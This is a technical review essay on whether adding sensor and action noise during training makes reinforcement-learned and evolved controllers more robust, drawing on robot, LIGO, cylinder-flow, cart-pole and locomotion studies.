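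Venkataraman and Seiler tested whether reinforcement learning can find such a filter, using a policy with two internal memory variables on a small linear system with noisy, incomplete measurements. Their search adjusted four parameters, without building in the known form of the optimal controller, and reached a cost within 8.3 percent of the optimum. It started from 30,000 random settings, and for convenience they calculated the expected rewards exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs. The result shows that a good policy with memory can be found on a small problem, but a large network that learns from noisy samples has a harder task.

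A memoryless policy can change only its response to the current reading, but sometimes that is enough. If the controller can push x directly by −k times the reading, and effort is not penalized, the best k is 0.62 for V = 1 and 0.095 for V = 100, the same as the Kalman weights. This policy controls x as accurately as one with memory, because the small corrections add up in the plant. That cannot happen if the action is a single decision, such as an emergency shutdown. At V = 100, a memoryless policy then has to base the decision on a reading with a typical error of 10, while a policy with memory can use an estimate with an error of 3.

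### The best decision is often still a threshold

A controller can respond to an estimate smoothly or switch at a threshold. The main objection to the case for training noise is that switching is often optimal, even with noise. In Venkataraman and Seiler's linear problem with quadratic cost, sensor noise changes the filter but not the response to its estimate, which is smooth even without noise. In many other problems, the optimal response is a threshold whether or not there is noise.

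Detecting when a machine has developed a fault is a clear example. In *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, Krishnamurthy (2015) models a system that changes at an unknown random time and a controller that receives noisy measurements before and after the change. At each step, the controller can wait or announce the change. The penalty for a late announcement is proportional to the delay, and the penalty for a false alarm is fixed. The best policy uses all the measurements so far to compute the probability that the change has happened, and announces it once this probability passes a fixed threshold. This result holds for any distribution of measurement noise. More noise may change the threshold and how quickly the probability moves, but the policy still switches abruptly from waiting to announcing.

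This threshold is less fragile than one on a raw reading. Suppose readings average 0 before the change and 1 after it, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout, and the initial probability of a change is 1 percent. A reading of 2 multiplies the odds of a change by about 4.5, which raises the probability to just 4 percent. Four such readings in a row raise it to about 80 percent, even if we ignore the chance of a new change in the meantime. A threshold of 75 percent would therefore trigger the alarm after four such readings but not after one.

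Bang-bang control can remain optimal under noise. Davis and Clark (1979), in *On 'predicted miss' stochastic control problems*, give a new proof of a result by Beneš. The task is to steer a randomly disturbed linear system so that it ends as close as possible to a target line or plane, using actions of limited size. The best controller predicts which side of the target the system would end on with no further control, and pushes at full strength the other way. Christopeit and Helmes (1988), in *On Stochastic 'Bang-Bang' Control for Linear Diffusions with Point Process Observations*, extend this to a controller that receives only a series of events, such as the clicks of a counter, whose rate depends on the state. The best policy still pushes at full strength, in a direction set by the estimated miss.

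Whether noise removes a jump therefore depends a lot on how the reward treats partial actions. In the earlier example, the correct action is −1 below zero and 1 above it. If the reward is the action multiplied by the correct action, a half-strength action gets half the reward of a full-strength one when it is right and half the penalty when it is wrong. The best memoryless policy is then still to switch fully at a reading of zero, whatever the noise level. But if the reward falls with the square of the action error, partial actions are better near zero. The best policy then follows the smooth curve 2Φ(y/s) − 1, where y is the reading, with a maximum slope of about 8 for s = 0.1. It reduces the loss from 0.32 with a full switch to 0.23. Noise produced the same curve earlier by blurring a switch, but here the policy itself has that shape and keeps it when the noise is off.

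Noise therefore removes the benefit of precision finer than the noise, but it does not discourage thresholds in general. In the safety-distance example without noise, aiming just 0.01 past the limit reduces the reward by 10. With noise of s = 0.1, aiming 0.01 above or below the best distance reduces the expected reward by less than 0.002, because the expected reward is nearly flat there. A controller can still use a threshold, but its success no longer depends on the exact value. This is compatible with Jakobi's conditions, which do not require a controller to respond smoothly. A trained network may also keep a sharp jump because the jump does no harm, so only measurements of actual policies can show whether noise has made them smoother.

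## Has training noise helped controllers move from simulation to hardware?

Controllers that work in simulation often do worse on a real machine, a problem that roboticists call the reality gap. Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey of the University of Sussex argued in 1992 that simulations for robot training should include realistic noise. They also suggested that extra noise might compensate for a simulation's errors, because a controller that copes with the noise may also cope with the errors. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested these ideas on a small robot in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995).

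### Three noise levels on a small robot

The robot, a Khepera, is a cylinder 5.8 cm wide with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and measure light. Jakobi and colleagues built a simulation from measurements of the real robot and used it to produce controllers for two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to reach a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena.

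The method was artificial evolution, not reinforcement learning. Each run started with 64 random recurrent neural networks. The program scored a network on two simulated 20-second trials, and a run consisted of 1,000 of these evaluations. Networks with high scores were more likely to produce randomly altered offspring, which replaced weaker networks. Unlike an actor-critic algorithm, evolution uses only each network's total score. The theoretical arguments for noise still largely apply, because they concern how noise changes the average score, not how an algorithm searches for a high one.

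Jakobi and colleagues gave the simulated sensors and motors either no noise, roughly Gaussian noise of the size measured on the real robot, or noise with twice that standard deviation. They did five runs for each task and noise level, thirty in all. They then ran the evolved controllers on the real robot and gave each one two marks out of ten, one for the quality of its behavior in simulation and one for how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulation.

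For obstacle avoidance, the marks were:

| Noise in simulation | Quality, five runs | Average | Match, five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 4, 3, 5 | 4.0 | 8, 7, 5, 7, 4 | 6.2 |
| Measured | 8, 5, 4, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 8, 9, 7, 9, 7 | 8.0 |
| Double | 4, 8, 4, 5, 3 | 4.8 | 8, 8, 5, 6, 7 | 6.8 |

For light seeking, they were:

| Noise in simulation | Quality, five runs | Average | Match, five runs | Average |
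|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 4, 6, 8, 8 | 6.4 | 4, 6, 8, 4, 6 | 5.6 |
| Measured | 5, 8, 9, 7, 5 | 6.8 | 8, 6, 9, 6, 10 | 7.8 |
| Double | 7, 5, 3, 8, 6 | 5.8 | 2, 6, 7, 6, 6 | 5.4 |

Measured noise gave the best average in every column. Over both tasks together, the match score averaged 7.9 with measured noise, 5.9 without noise and 6.1 with double noise. The standard error of these differences is about 0.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Biased scoring is a bigger worry, because the researchers marked their own robots by eye and don't mention hiding the noise level from the judges. Neither the match score nor the quality score directly measures success on the real robot. One light-seeking controller got 10 for its match but only 5 for quality, so it was equally mediocre in simulation and on the real robot.

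The failures show more clearly what noise does. One controller trained without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees, which took the simulated robot around the arena indefinitely. It was blind on one side, but that didn't matter as long as every turn was exact. The real robot's turns never were, so it strayed from this path and hit objects. This resembles threshold reliance, except that the controller depended on an exact turn size rather than an exact sensor reading.

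A light seeker from the double-noise runs failed for the opposite reason. It had a light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were only just lit, and the network's inputs were too coarse to register both at once. In simulation, the heavy noise acted as dither, smoothing this switch-like response. It occasionally pushed both inputs up together and drove the robot forward. The controller depended on this noise. The real robot had less of it, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp. This controller got 7 for quality and 2 for its match.

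Jakobi and colleagues also point out that selection is less reliable with either no noise or too much. Without noise, a brittle strategy can score very high from two lucky starting positions. The same network can get very different scores on two evaluations if there is too much noise. More trials per evaluation would reduce both problems, so they should matter less in modern reinforcement learning, which uses far more simulated experience. But more trials would not have helped the light seeker, which did well in simulation because the extra noise was always there.

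### Varying the simulation from trial to trial

In 1997, Jakobi proposed changing the simulation between trials so that controllers cannot rely on any one version of it. He called this the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis.

The designer first lists the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, and models them, perhaps crudely. Jakobi calls these interactions the base set. The simulation also needs many arbitrary details that have no reliable counterpart in reality. The designer varies these details so much from trial to trial that any controller that depends on them will sometimes fail. The designer also varies the base set slightly, enough to cover the model's errors but not so much that no good controller evolves. If a controller succeeds consistently despite this variation, Jakobi expects it to work on the real robot, however inaccurate the simulation.

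Ordinary sensor noise has only a small role in this scheme. The simulation includes it because real sensors are noisy, and Jakobi recommends varying its level between trials too. Most of the other variation is fixed within a trial, so it resembles domain randomization more than measurement noise.

Jakobi tried this on two robots. In the first test, a Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn toward that side at a T-junction. The simulation contained only straight corridors, so at the junction the program moved the robot into the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. This put a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the readings from that part of the wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the corridor's width from 13 to 23 cm, gave each trial its own fixed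 errors in wheel speed and infrared sensitivity, and added fresh random noise to every reading, roughly as large as the noise on the real robot. One of the evolved networks made the correct turn in all 60 trials on the real robot, including 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

The second robot, which had a camera and hung from a frame, had to steer toward a white triangle rather than a white square while lamps above it flashed at different frequencies. In the simulation, pixels showing a dark wall had a brightness between 0 and 13, and pixels showing a white shape had a brightness of 14 or 15. Within those ranges, the values changed over time in some trials, changed as the robot turned in others, and stayed constant in the rest. Jakobi also varied the angle of the camera's mirror and the corners of the shapes. The evolved network reached the triangle in 98 of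 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. To do so, it had to distinguish brightness values up to 13 from values of 14 and above. The variation had removed other clues but left this threshold, which also works in the real arena.

Controllers that earlier researchers had evolved on the physical robot were about 80 percent reliable in steady light and failed completely under the flashing lamps. This comparison favors Jakobi's method, but he also changed the network's design, which may explain some of the difference. The older design had repeatedly failed to evolve in the varied simulation. Neither experiment included a controller evolved in the same simulation without the variation. In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton later added noise to the network's weights instead, but used a simulation with random friction in place of the real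 world.

### A policy for a gravitational-wave detector

LIGO detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors about four kilometers apart. Feedback loops keep the mirrors aligned despite ground vibration and the pressure of the laser. The loops' angle sensors work well below a few hertz (cycles per second), but between 10 and 30 hertz their noise is orders of magnitude larger than the mirrors' motion. A controller that responds to readings in this range shakes the mirrors and can hide gravitational-wave signals. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, used reinforcement learning to reduce this unwanted response in the most difficult alignment loop.

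Their method, Deep Loop Shaping, uses a reward that depends on how fast signals vary. One score, between 0 and 1, measures how well the policy corrects slow alignment errors. Other scores measure how quiet its commands are between 8 and 30 hertz and at higher frequencies. The reward is the product of the scores, so it is high only when all of them are. The policy receives the last 256 readings, which cover one second.

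Buchli and colleagues trained the policy in a linear simulation fitted to measurements from the LIGO observatory in Livingston. The simulation included random ground vibration (process noise) and sensor noise, both with frequency content estimated from the real detector. At the start of each episode, they multiplied the ground vibration by a random factor between 1 and 5 and shifted the frequency of an unstable resonance in the mirrors by up to 20 percent in either direction.

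Before using the detector, the researchers tested candidate policies under harsher simulated conditions. They raised ground vibration to up to ten times normal, shifted the resonances by up to 20 percent and added delays of up to 50 control steps, or about 0.2 seconds. They also added sudden steps, pulses and short oscillating bursts that resembled disturbances seen at LIGO. During a burst near the unstable resonance, the chosen policy reacted mildly, while a mathematically optimized linear controller reacted aggressively. Buchli and colleagues attribute this difference to a built-in limit on the policy's output, not to training noise.

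On December 5, 2024, the policy controlled the loop at Livingston for more than ten minutes. Between 10 and 30 hertz, the size of its commands was 0.025 in LIGO's control units, compared with 0.79 for the usual controller. The reduction was more than 30-fold overall and reached 100-fold in parts of the range. The tradeoff was a larger alignment error of 33 units, compared with 11.3 for the usual controller. The larger error is about 80 nanoradians, still well below the design limit of 250. Training with realistic noise should, in theory, weaken a policy's response to noisy readings, but here the reward also encouraged this directly.

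An earlier policy's result also makes it harder to attribute the thirtyfold reduction to training noise. That policy trained with the same random noise and the same variation in the plant, but when it ran for almost an hour in August 2024, it reduced the same commands only about fourfold, from 0.68 to 0.16. It received half as many past readings, had a different network and used a simpler score for alignment errors. Conditions at the detector may have differed a little between the two dates, but these design differences probably explain most of the improvement from fourfold to thirtyfold.

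Buchli and colleagues do not report results for a policy trained without noise, but there is good reason to expect that one would fail. With perfect simulated sensors, a policy could respond strongly between 10 and 30 hertz with little penalty, because the mirrors barely move at those frequencies and the policy would have almost nothing to respond to. On the real detector, the same response would turn sensor noise into motion. This argument is convincing for LIGO, where sensor noise is the main problem, but weaker for machines with better sensors.

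### Separating noise from everything else

Many robot studies combine several kinds of randomness. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blurs a quadrotor's depth images, adds random errors of 5 percent to its simulated movement, and varies its mass and moments of inertia by 10 percent. In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026) add small Gaussian errors to position, orientation and velocity readings as a precaution against real sensor noise. They compare policies trained with different rewards and rules for ending an episode, but not with different noise.

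When a policy trained with both sensor noise and a varied simulated plant flies successfully, the flight shows that the combination was sufficient, but not what the noise contributed. The noise may have had no effect. Either ingredient alone may be enough, in which case removing them one at a time would make both look useless. Or each may work only with the other, in which case removing either would make it look like the whole cause of success. To distinguish these cases, researchers need four policies: one trained with both ingredients, one with only sensor noise, one with only plant variation, and one with neither.

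An accurate simulation may also explain the success. In *E2E-Fly*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained quadrotor policies for tasks such as hovering and racing without adding noise to position, velocity or orientation readings or varying the aircraft's physical properties. The policies still worked on real quadrotors without further training. Sun and colleagues credit careful measurement of the aircraft and its delays, which they reproduced in the simulation. Omitting the delays alone could cause oscillations or complete loss of control. For tasks that used camera images, however, they found noiseless training insufficient and added noise to the depth data. These results show that a policy can transfer without sensor noise in training, but not whether noise would have made the flights more reliable.

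A few studies remove one part of the training at a time. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) tests the effect of removing random forces, random variation in the quadrotor's response to commands, and random control delays. It uses a setup that combines real hardware with simulation, but it does not test the effect of removing sensor noise.

The closest comparison comes from a four-legged robot. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing*, Plozza, Apostol and colleagues (2025) trained it to climb steps using a map of ground heights at 77 points around its body. During training, they added Gaussian noise to the heights, drawn afresh for every point at every time step, and an offset to the whole map, which stayed constant for seven seconds. They then trained a second policy with the noise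 but without the offset. Its reward in simulation was only slightly lower, but it did worse on real steps, even when the robot used its more accurate method of tracking its own movement.

In this experiment, training with zero-mean noise did not replace training with a bias, which averaging cannot remove. The experiment also shows that simulated rewards can be misleading, since a third policy, trained with less variation in the robot and its surroundings, earned the highest reward in simulation but performed poorly on the real steps.

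But Plozza and colleagues never removed the fresh noise alone, and a short literature search found no hardware study from 2025 or 2026 that did. Such a study would need many tests. With 20 flights per policy, success rates of 90 and 70 percent would differ by only about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. It would also have to repeat the training several times, because identical settings can produce very different controllers. The five Khepera light seekers that evolved with double noise, for example, received marks from 2 to 7 for matching reality.

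## Do policies trained with noise perform better under noise?

Hardware studies rarely vary the training noise alone, but simulations can do so easily. Researchers can train policies at several noise levels, including zero, and then test every policy at every level. Two groups published grids of such results in 2020 and 2022, for very different plants. In both, policies trained without noise generally did best, even in noisy tests, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests.

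### What the grid should look like

The randomly drifting quantity from the Kalman filter example also makes a small example of what to expect if training works perfectly. A memoryless controller again pushes it toward zero by k times the current reading. If the sensor's error has standard deviation s, the quantity's long-run variance just before each push is

(1 + k²s²) / (k(2 − k))

Perfect training finds the k that makes this as small as possible. The table gives the quantity's typical distance from zero for policies trained and tested at three noise levels:

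| Noise in training | Best k | Tested at s = 0 | Tested at s = 1 | Tested at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 10.0 |
| s = 1 | 0.62 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 6.8 |
| s = 10 | 0.095 | 2.35 | 2.36 | 3.2 |

In each test, the policy trained at the noise level being tested performs best. The benefit is large when the noise is ten times the size of the real changes (3.2 instead of 10.0) but small when the two are equal (1.27 instead of 1.41). However, when the sensor is perfect, the policy trained for heavy noise does more than twice as badly as the one trained without noise.

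The policy trained at the test noise level should perform best on any plant, not just this one. All the policies in a grid normally use the same kind of network, so training at s = 10 could have produced the policy that training at s = 0 produced. If the policy trained at s = 0 still performs better at s = 10, then training at s = 10 missed a better policy. This assumes that training and testing score policies in the same way, which is only roughly true. But if policies trained without noise clearly win at a noise level that other policies trained on, this suggests that the learning algorithm had trouble, and gives little evidence about which policy is best under noise.

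### Drag on a cylinder

*Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning* (Paris, Beneddine and Dandois, 2020) simulates a two-dimensional flow past a cylinder. Vortices break away alternately from the cylinder's top and bottom, which increases its drag. Two small jets, one at the top and one at the bottom, can counteract this. Twelve sensors behind the cylinder measure the pressure, and the policy sets the strength of the jets from the current readings alone. The reward is minus the drag, with a penalty for lift that persists over a whole vortex cycle.

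The researchers added noise to the readings according to

noisy reading = true reading + σ · p · z

where p is the average pressure over all the sensors at that moment, z is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian, and σ sets the noise level. They then tested a policy that had trained without noise:

| Noise level σ | Signal's variation divided by noise | Average drag reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no noise | 18.4% |
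| 0.05 | 0.33 | 18.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 14.2% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 13.1% |

A reduction of 18.4 percent is about as much as the cylinder's drag would fall if the vortices disappeared completely. The noise is also much heavier than it appears from σ, which is a fraction of the average pressure. The pressure hardly varies once the policy has calmed the flow, so even at σ = 0.05 the noise is three times as large as the variation that the policy needs to detect. At σ = 1, it is fifty times as large, and the policy still keeps 71 percent of its drag reduction.

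Paris and colleagues also trained policies at noise levels up to 0.1, with twenty runs per level, and tested them at levels from 0 to 1. Training noise made little difference. The policies trained without noise seemed slightly more robust overall, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that training for this task did not need to include measurement noise.

They attribute this to feedback. A wrong reading causes a wrong action, but the next reading shows the result and the policy can correct it, so errors do not build up. Unrelated errors from one reading to the next probably also help, they add.

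Their analysis of the flow supports this. The calmed flow responds noticeably only to disturbances slower than about 0.15 cycles per time unit. The policy acts four times per time unit, so fresh random errors are spread over frequencies up to 2 cycles per time unit. If the errors in the jets vary as fast as the errors in the readings, only about 7.5 percent of their power is at frequencies that affect the flow much. The flow therefore averages out most of the noise, which leaves little for the policy to learn.

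The experiment was unlikely to show a benefit from training with noise. At σ = 0.1, the strongest training noise, the policy trained without noise loses only 0.6 percentage points of drag reduction, so even a perfect policy could hardly do better. The noise-free policy loses 4.2 points at σ = 0.5 and 5.3 points at σ = 1, which leaves more room for improvement, but no policy was trained at those levels.

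Calling these policies "noise-free" is also slightly misleading. Their learning algorithm, a variant of PPO, picks actions at random around the policy's mean action. Sensor errors affect the flow only by changing the jets, because the policy has no memory for them to corrupt. So the noise-free policies were already trained to recover from random errors in the jets, although the algorithm reduces this randomness as performance settles.

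### The cart-pole

The cart-pole results look much less favorable to training noise. Glossop and colleagues trained policies with two algorithms, PPO and RAP. RAP also trains a group of adversaries to disturb the policy, and trains the policy against adversaries drawn from that group. The researchers added white noise (a new random value at every step) in one of three places: the force on the cart, the four measured quantities, or the plant itself, as random taps on the pole. They trained each policy for a million steps.

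Policies trained with little or no noise almost always did best, even at higher levels of test noise. With noisy forces on the cart, training noise made no visible difference except at a few high values, where performance dropped sharply. With taps on the pole, performance declined gradually as training noise increased, although heavy training noise helped slightly when the test noise was also heavy. With noise in the readings, any amount during training reduced the average score to nearly zero.

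To check whether the noisy runs needed more time, Glossop and colleagues trained PPO policies for 1.5 and 2 million steps. The policies trained with noise still did worse than the noise-free ones, and their small benefit under heavy noise shrank. The longer runs included only taps on the pole, so Glossop and colleagues did not check whether more training would have helped the policies with noisy readings, which had failed most severely.

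A trade-off for robustness cannot explain that failure. In the small example, the policy trained for heavy noise was sluggish, but it still controlled the quantity. The cart-pole policies trained with noise scored almost nothing, while those trained without it did fairly well when white noise affected their readings. Training with noise could have produced those same policies, but it didn't. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the learner may be unable to learn the behavior of the cart-pole and the noise at the same time.

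Constant offsets hurt the noise-free policies more than white noise did, and tests with other shapes of error fit this pattern. Readings that were wrong for just two steps hardly affected performance, even when the error was very large. When the error rose and fell in repeated waves, performance quickly dropped to zero as the waves grew. A triangular wave, which returns gradually to its starting value, did damage at lower levels than a sawtooth wave, which jumps back. White noise was thus one of the easier tests, and training with more of it targeted a type of error that the policies already handled reasonably well.

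Varying the plant during training gave better results. In a supplementary experiment, Glossop and colleagues trained PPO policies with random pole lengths, pole masses and cart masses, but without noise in the readings. They then tested the policies with noise in both readings and forces. The average error was 2.53 for ordinary PPO and between 0.35 and 0.63 for the policies trained on varied plants. Ordinary PPO's error had a standard deviation of almost 6, so a few complete failures probably account for most of the difference. The benefit may depend on the task, since varying the plant gave no obvious advantage on a simulated quadrotor.

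### When noise disrupts learning

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) followed up on the cart-pole result by studying how noise disrupts learning. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards randomness with an entropy bonus and learns repeatedly from stored experience. They simulated a walking humanoid, a running four-legged robot and a running two-legged robot, and added Gaussian noise to the readings or actions.

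Bordne and Biedenkapp suspected that early and late experience don't count equally in training, so errors that average to zero might not cancel out even over a long run. Neural networks can lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data, so a network may fit its first noisy samples too closely and then respond too little to later ones. To measure plasticity, the researchers added small random offsets to a network's own predictions and tested how much of these offsets the network could learn in a fixed number of steps.

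Even mild noise in the readings greatly reduced SAC's scores on the humanoid and the four-legged robot, while noise in the actions noticeably reduced them only at higher levels. Bordne and Biedenkapp present this as confirming the cart-pole result, but the evidence is too weak to confirm it because they do not report how policies trained without noise perform under the same noise. Noisy readings make a task harder, so some loss is unavoidable even with perfect learning.

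Their experiment with resets is more informative. Every 200,000 steps, they replaced the networks' weights with new random ones and let the networks learn again. This improved performance on the two harder tasks, most of all on the four-legged robot. Averaged over the three tasks, the advantage of resets grew as the readings became noisier. Resets did not make the readings more accurate, so some of ordinary SAC's drop in performance must have come from poor learning. However, resets no longer helped on the humanoid at the highest level of reading noise, and their advantage did not grow with the level of action noise.

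Loss of plasticity is only part of the explanation. The worst case was the four-legged robot at the highest level of reading noise, where the critic's estimates of future reward grew out of control and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp consider this instability more damaging than the gradual loss of plasticity. On the two-legged walker, the easiest of the three tasks, noise kept the networks more plastic. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that it stopped the networks from settling too early on simple behavior.

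### Noise on one sensor

Training noise clearly helped in an experiment that added it to one sensor. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) trained SAC policies to move five simulated robots, including the Half-Cheetah. When they added Gaussian noise to one sensor, the first number in the policy's input, performance fell rapidly. It also fell when the sensor failed and output only zeros or a large constant. New SAC policies trained with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on the same sensor coped much better with noise there.

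These policies had learned to ignore the sensor. Raffin and colleagues showed that the robots did not need it. Their much simpler controller plans its movements without sensors, moving each joint back and forth in a fixed rhythm. It has about a dozen adjustable numbers in total and performs about as well as PPO on these tasks. Ordinary SAC had come to depend on the sensor anyway, presumably because nothing in noise-free training discouraged this.

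This case is so favorable because noise in one sensor penalizes only steep responses to that sensor. If the other readings are enough for the task, the policy can ignore the noisy one and perform almost as well. In the cart-pole and SAC experiments with noisy readings, the noise affected every reading at once, so the policy had no clean readings to use instead. A policy that ignores a sensor is also unaffected by a constant offset in it, so this is an unusual case in which zero-mean noise should also protect against bias.

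The result therefore doesn't show that training noise helps a policy use a noisy sensor it needs. It also covers only one level of training noise besides zero, so it doesn't show how much noise is best.

### Noise in copied behavior

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded actions, usually a human's, without any reward. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) studied why some imitation methods work so well for robot arms. One of their own methods guesses an action and then refines it, and adding noise to the action during training improves this method. In a side experiment, they added noise to the observations instead.

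They tried two versions of this on three network designs and two simulated tasks. The success rate was zero in ten of the twelve combinations. The other two used the same network. Its best success rate fell from 79 to 61 percent on a task that requires long, coordinated movements, and from 92 to 13 percent on one that requires a robot to assemble a frame and hang a tool with great precision.

Pan and colleagues attribute the failures to conflicts in the data. Two moments in the demonstrations may have similar observations but require different actions. Noise can make the observations overlap, and a policy trained to minimize squared error then learns something close to the average of the two actions, which may be useless for a precise insertion. A reinforcement learner would get little reward when the average action failed and could settle on one of the alternatives, but an imitation learner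 gets no such feedback. But this averaging is unlikely to explain ten scores of exactly zero, and Pan and colleagues also report that training became unstable.

The experiment measures how much performance a policy loses when it is trained with noisy observations and then tested with clean ones. It doesn't test whether training with noise would have helped if the test observations were noisy too. It is weak evidence about learned feedback controllers in general, but it shows that noise can ruin training even when the learner has no critic whose estimates could grow out of control.

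### Why the results differ

One reason is that the same noise level can represent very different amounts of disturbance. In the cylinder experiment, σ = 0.05 lowered drag reduction by 0.3 points. In the SAC experiment, noise of 0.05 in the readings made learning collapse on the four-legged robot. The first number is a fraction of the average pressure, while the second is an error of the same size in every reading, whatever its units and normal range. On a cart-pole, an error of 0.05 would hardly matter in the cart's position, where it is 5 centimeters, but would matter in the pole's angle, where it is almost 3 degrees. Bordne and Biedenkapp list this use of the same noise for every reading as a limitation of their study and call for noise that matches the scale of each signal. The Khepera experiment, in which training noise did seem to help, used noise measured on the real robot's sensors.

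Memory may also affect whether training with noise helps. The cylinder policy responded only to the current readings, as do standard PPO and SAC policies like those in the other reinforcement learning experiments. Such policies can learn to respond less strongly or rely on different sensors, but they cannot learn to average readings over time.

Responding less strongly was enough in the small example because the quantity only drifts, but a pole falls over if the corrections are too weak. If the quantity also grew by 20 percent per step on its own, any k below 0.2 would let it grow without limit, including 0.095, the best value for heavy noise in the original example. A memoryless policy for an unstable plant can therefore adapt to noise only to a limited extent, and training with noise helps it less. The Khepera's recurrent networks had memory, but that experiment did not test whether memory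 was why noise helped.

The effect of the training budget is harder to assess. Noise makes each trial's score less reliable, and if it doubles the random spread in scores, the learner needs four times as many trials to compare two policies equally well. Noisy training is therefore at a disadvantage in a grid that gives every policy the same number of steps. The longer cart-pole runs are evidence against this explanation for taps on the pole, but they only doubled the budget.

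The results thus disagree partly because they address two different questions. Most of the negative results show that current algorithms can have trouble learning from noisy readings, not that a policy which has learned successfully with noise is worse at handling it. A simple experiment could separate the two. Researchers could start with a good policy trained without noise, add noise to its readings in small steps, and continue training. On the cart-pole, such a policy would begin with a decent score under noise instead of having to learn to balance and to handle noise at the same time. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a recurrent network to test the value of averaging.

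## Is there direct evidence that noise changes what a policy relies on?

There is some direct evidence, but little of it comes from reinforcement learning. Most experiments measure reward, and a policy can earn more reward under noise for reasons unrelated to thresholds. In the small drifting example, training at s = 1 lowered the best k from 1 to 0.62 and improved the result under noise. But both policies are straight lines through zero, with no threshold and no memory, and the one trained with noise differs only in responding less to every reading.

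### Other reasons for a higher score

A policy that responds weakly can even appear skilled. Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Communication in modular robotic motor control*, trained neural networks to control two simulated arms. One task was to reach a target with the hand, and another was to hold the hand still against random pushes. The noise in each muscle command was proportional to its size. At medium noise, a single undivided network succeeded only 38 to 53 percent of the time, but at the highest noise its success rate recovered. Li and colleagues think that the networks at the highest noise barely activated the muscles, which kept the noise small and the hand fairly still. The recovery proved fragile when they made the pushes stronger.

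Noise in the actions also changes which states the learner visits, so the learner may find a better policy that still depends on thresholds as much as before. This benefit isn't guaranteed. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) added noise to the actions while collecting training data. All the models came close to the best possible performance, but those without noise got there faster and more steadily. The task was simple and the learning was supervised, so exploration may matter more elsewhere.

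A policy may also become more robust by learning a different route. If it steers a vehicle well to one side long before an obstacle, the vehicle rarely comes near the boundary between passing on the left and passing on the right, where the policy could still switch just as abruptly. Its score wouldn't show whether the control law had become smoother or the vehicle was just avoiding that region.

### Tests of what a policy relies on

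The simplest test is to plot the policy's action against one sensor reading while holding the others fixed. A vertical jump in the plot is a threshold. With several sensors, however, changing one reading alone can create combinations that never occur in practice, where the policy's response doesn't matter.

Pan and colleagues avoided this problem when they measured the local slopes of their robot-arm policies. They chose the 100 states where the actions in the recorded demonstrations differed most. From each state they changed the action slightly and let the simulator produce the next observation, so every observation was physically possible. They then compared the changes in observation with the changes in the policy's next action. Researchers could use the same method to compare policies trained with and without noise.

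A measured slope can depend on how far apart the readings are. Across a jump from −1 to 1, the measured slope keeps growing as the readings get closer, from 20 when they are 0.1 apart to 200 when they are 0.01 apart. Across the middle of a ramp between the same values, with a width of 0.1, it is 20 at both spacings.

Paris and colleagues made a related measurement of how much noise reaches the action. They compared the signal-to-noise ratio of the jets' commands with that of the pressure readings, but they did so for a policy trained without noise. Repeating this for their other policies would show whether training noise had changed how much reaches the action.

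A tester can check whether a policy's success depends on a threshold by shifting a sensor reading by a fixed amount and watching the reward. If the heated plate's thermometer reads 1°F low, Boyd's controller makes the plate 0.9°F too hot, and the error grows in proportion to the shift. But the policy that heats at any reading up to 152°F can now incur the large penalty. A sudden drop in reward after a small shift is a sign that the policy relies on a threshold, while a gradual decline may only mean that it is following its sensor.

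Replacing a reading with its running average, without retraining, tests whether a policy relies on persistent features. A policy that responds to lasting changes should do about as well as before, or better if the readings are noisy. Worse performance could also come from the delay that averaging adds. An average of the last 11 readings describes the plant as it was about five steps ago, and that delay alone can destabilize a fast system.

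Kong and Fresca (2026) made a similar substitution in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*. They controlled a simulated chaotic field with eight sensors and eight actuators. In one setting, the sensor noise was slightly larger than the signal, and the controller pushed every action almost to its upper or lower limit. Its accumulated cost with the raw readings was 134.98. Kong and Fresca then added a filter that predicted each reading from its previous estimate and the last action, and gave the new measurement a weight of one tenth. They did not retrain the controller, but its cost fell to 74.92.

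The switches worked well on a steady estimate and badly on single noisy readings, so the switching itself was not the problem. This is a good reason to measure the sharpness of a control law separately from its reliance on individual readings. A policy trained with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm, reached a cost of 71.93 without the filter and also kept its actions near their limits.

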